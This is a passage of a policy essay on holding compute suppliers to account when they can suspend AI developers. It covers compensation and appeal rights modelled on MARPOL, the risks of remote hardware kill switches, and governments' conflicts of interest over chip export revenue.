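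A supplier with this much power also needs someone to hold it to account. A developer can sue for breach of contract, as Nayara did, and a competition authority can act if a provider uses safety as an excuse to hurt a rival. Both remedies may come too late for a developer that has already lost its computing power. MARPOL partly deals with this problem in shipping by entitling a shipowner to compensation if officials detain a ship without good reason. A contract for computing power could give the developer the same right, along with written reasons for any suspension and a quick appeal to an independent panel.

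The opposite failure, in which a provider ignores a breach to protect its income, is harder to correct because the public is not a party to the contract and usually cannot sue. A regulator could require providers to report breaches and fine those that knowingly serve a developer without a valid certificate.

Hardware controls would need stronger limits, because whoever issued the licences could switch off many computers at once. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. Buyers already worry about hidden controls. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips could be disabled remotely. Nvidia denied that they could and argued publicly against building such switches. The switches could also give hackers a target.

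Governments are the last check on suppliers, but they have other goals too. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. A government that takes a share of the revenue from sales it had restricted for security reasons might also relax a safety condition if the offer was good enough.
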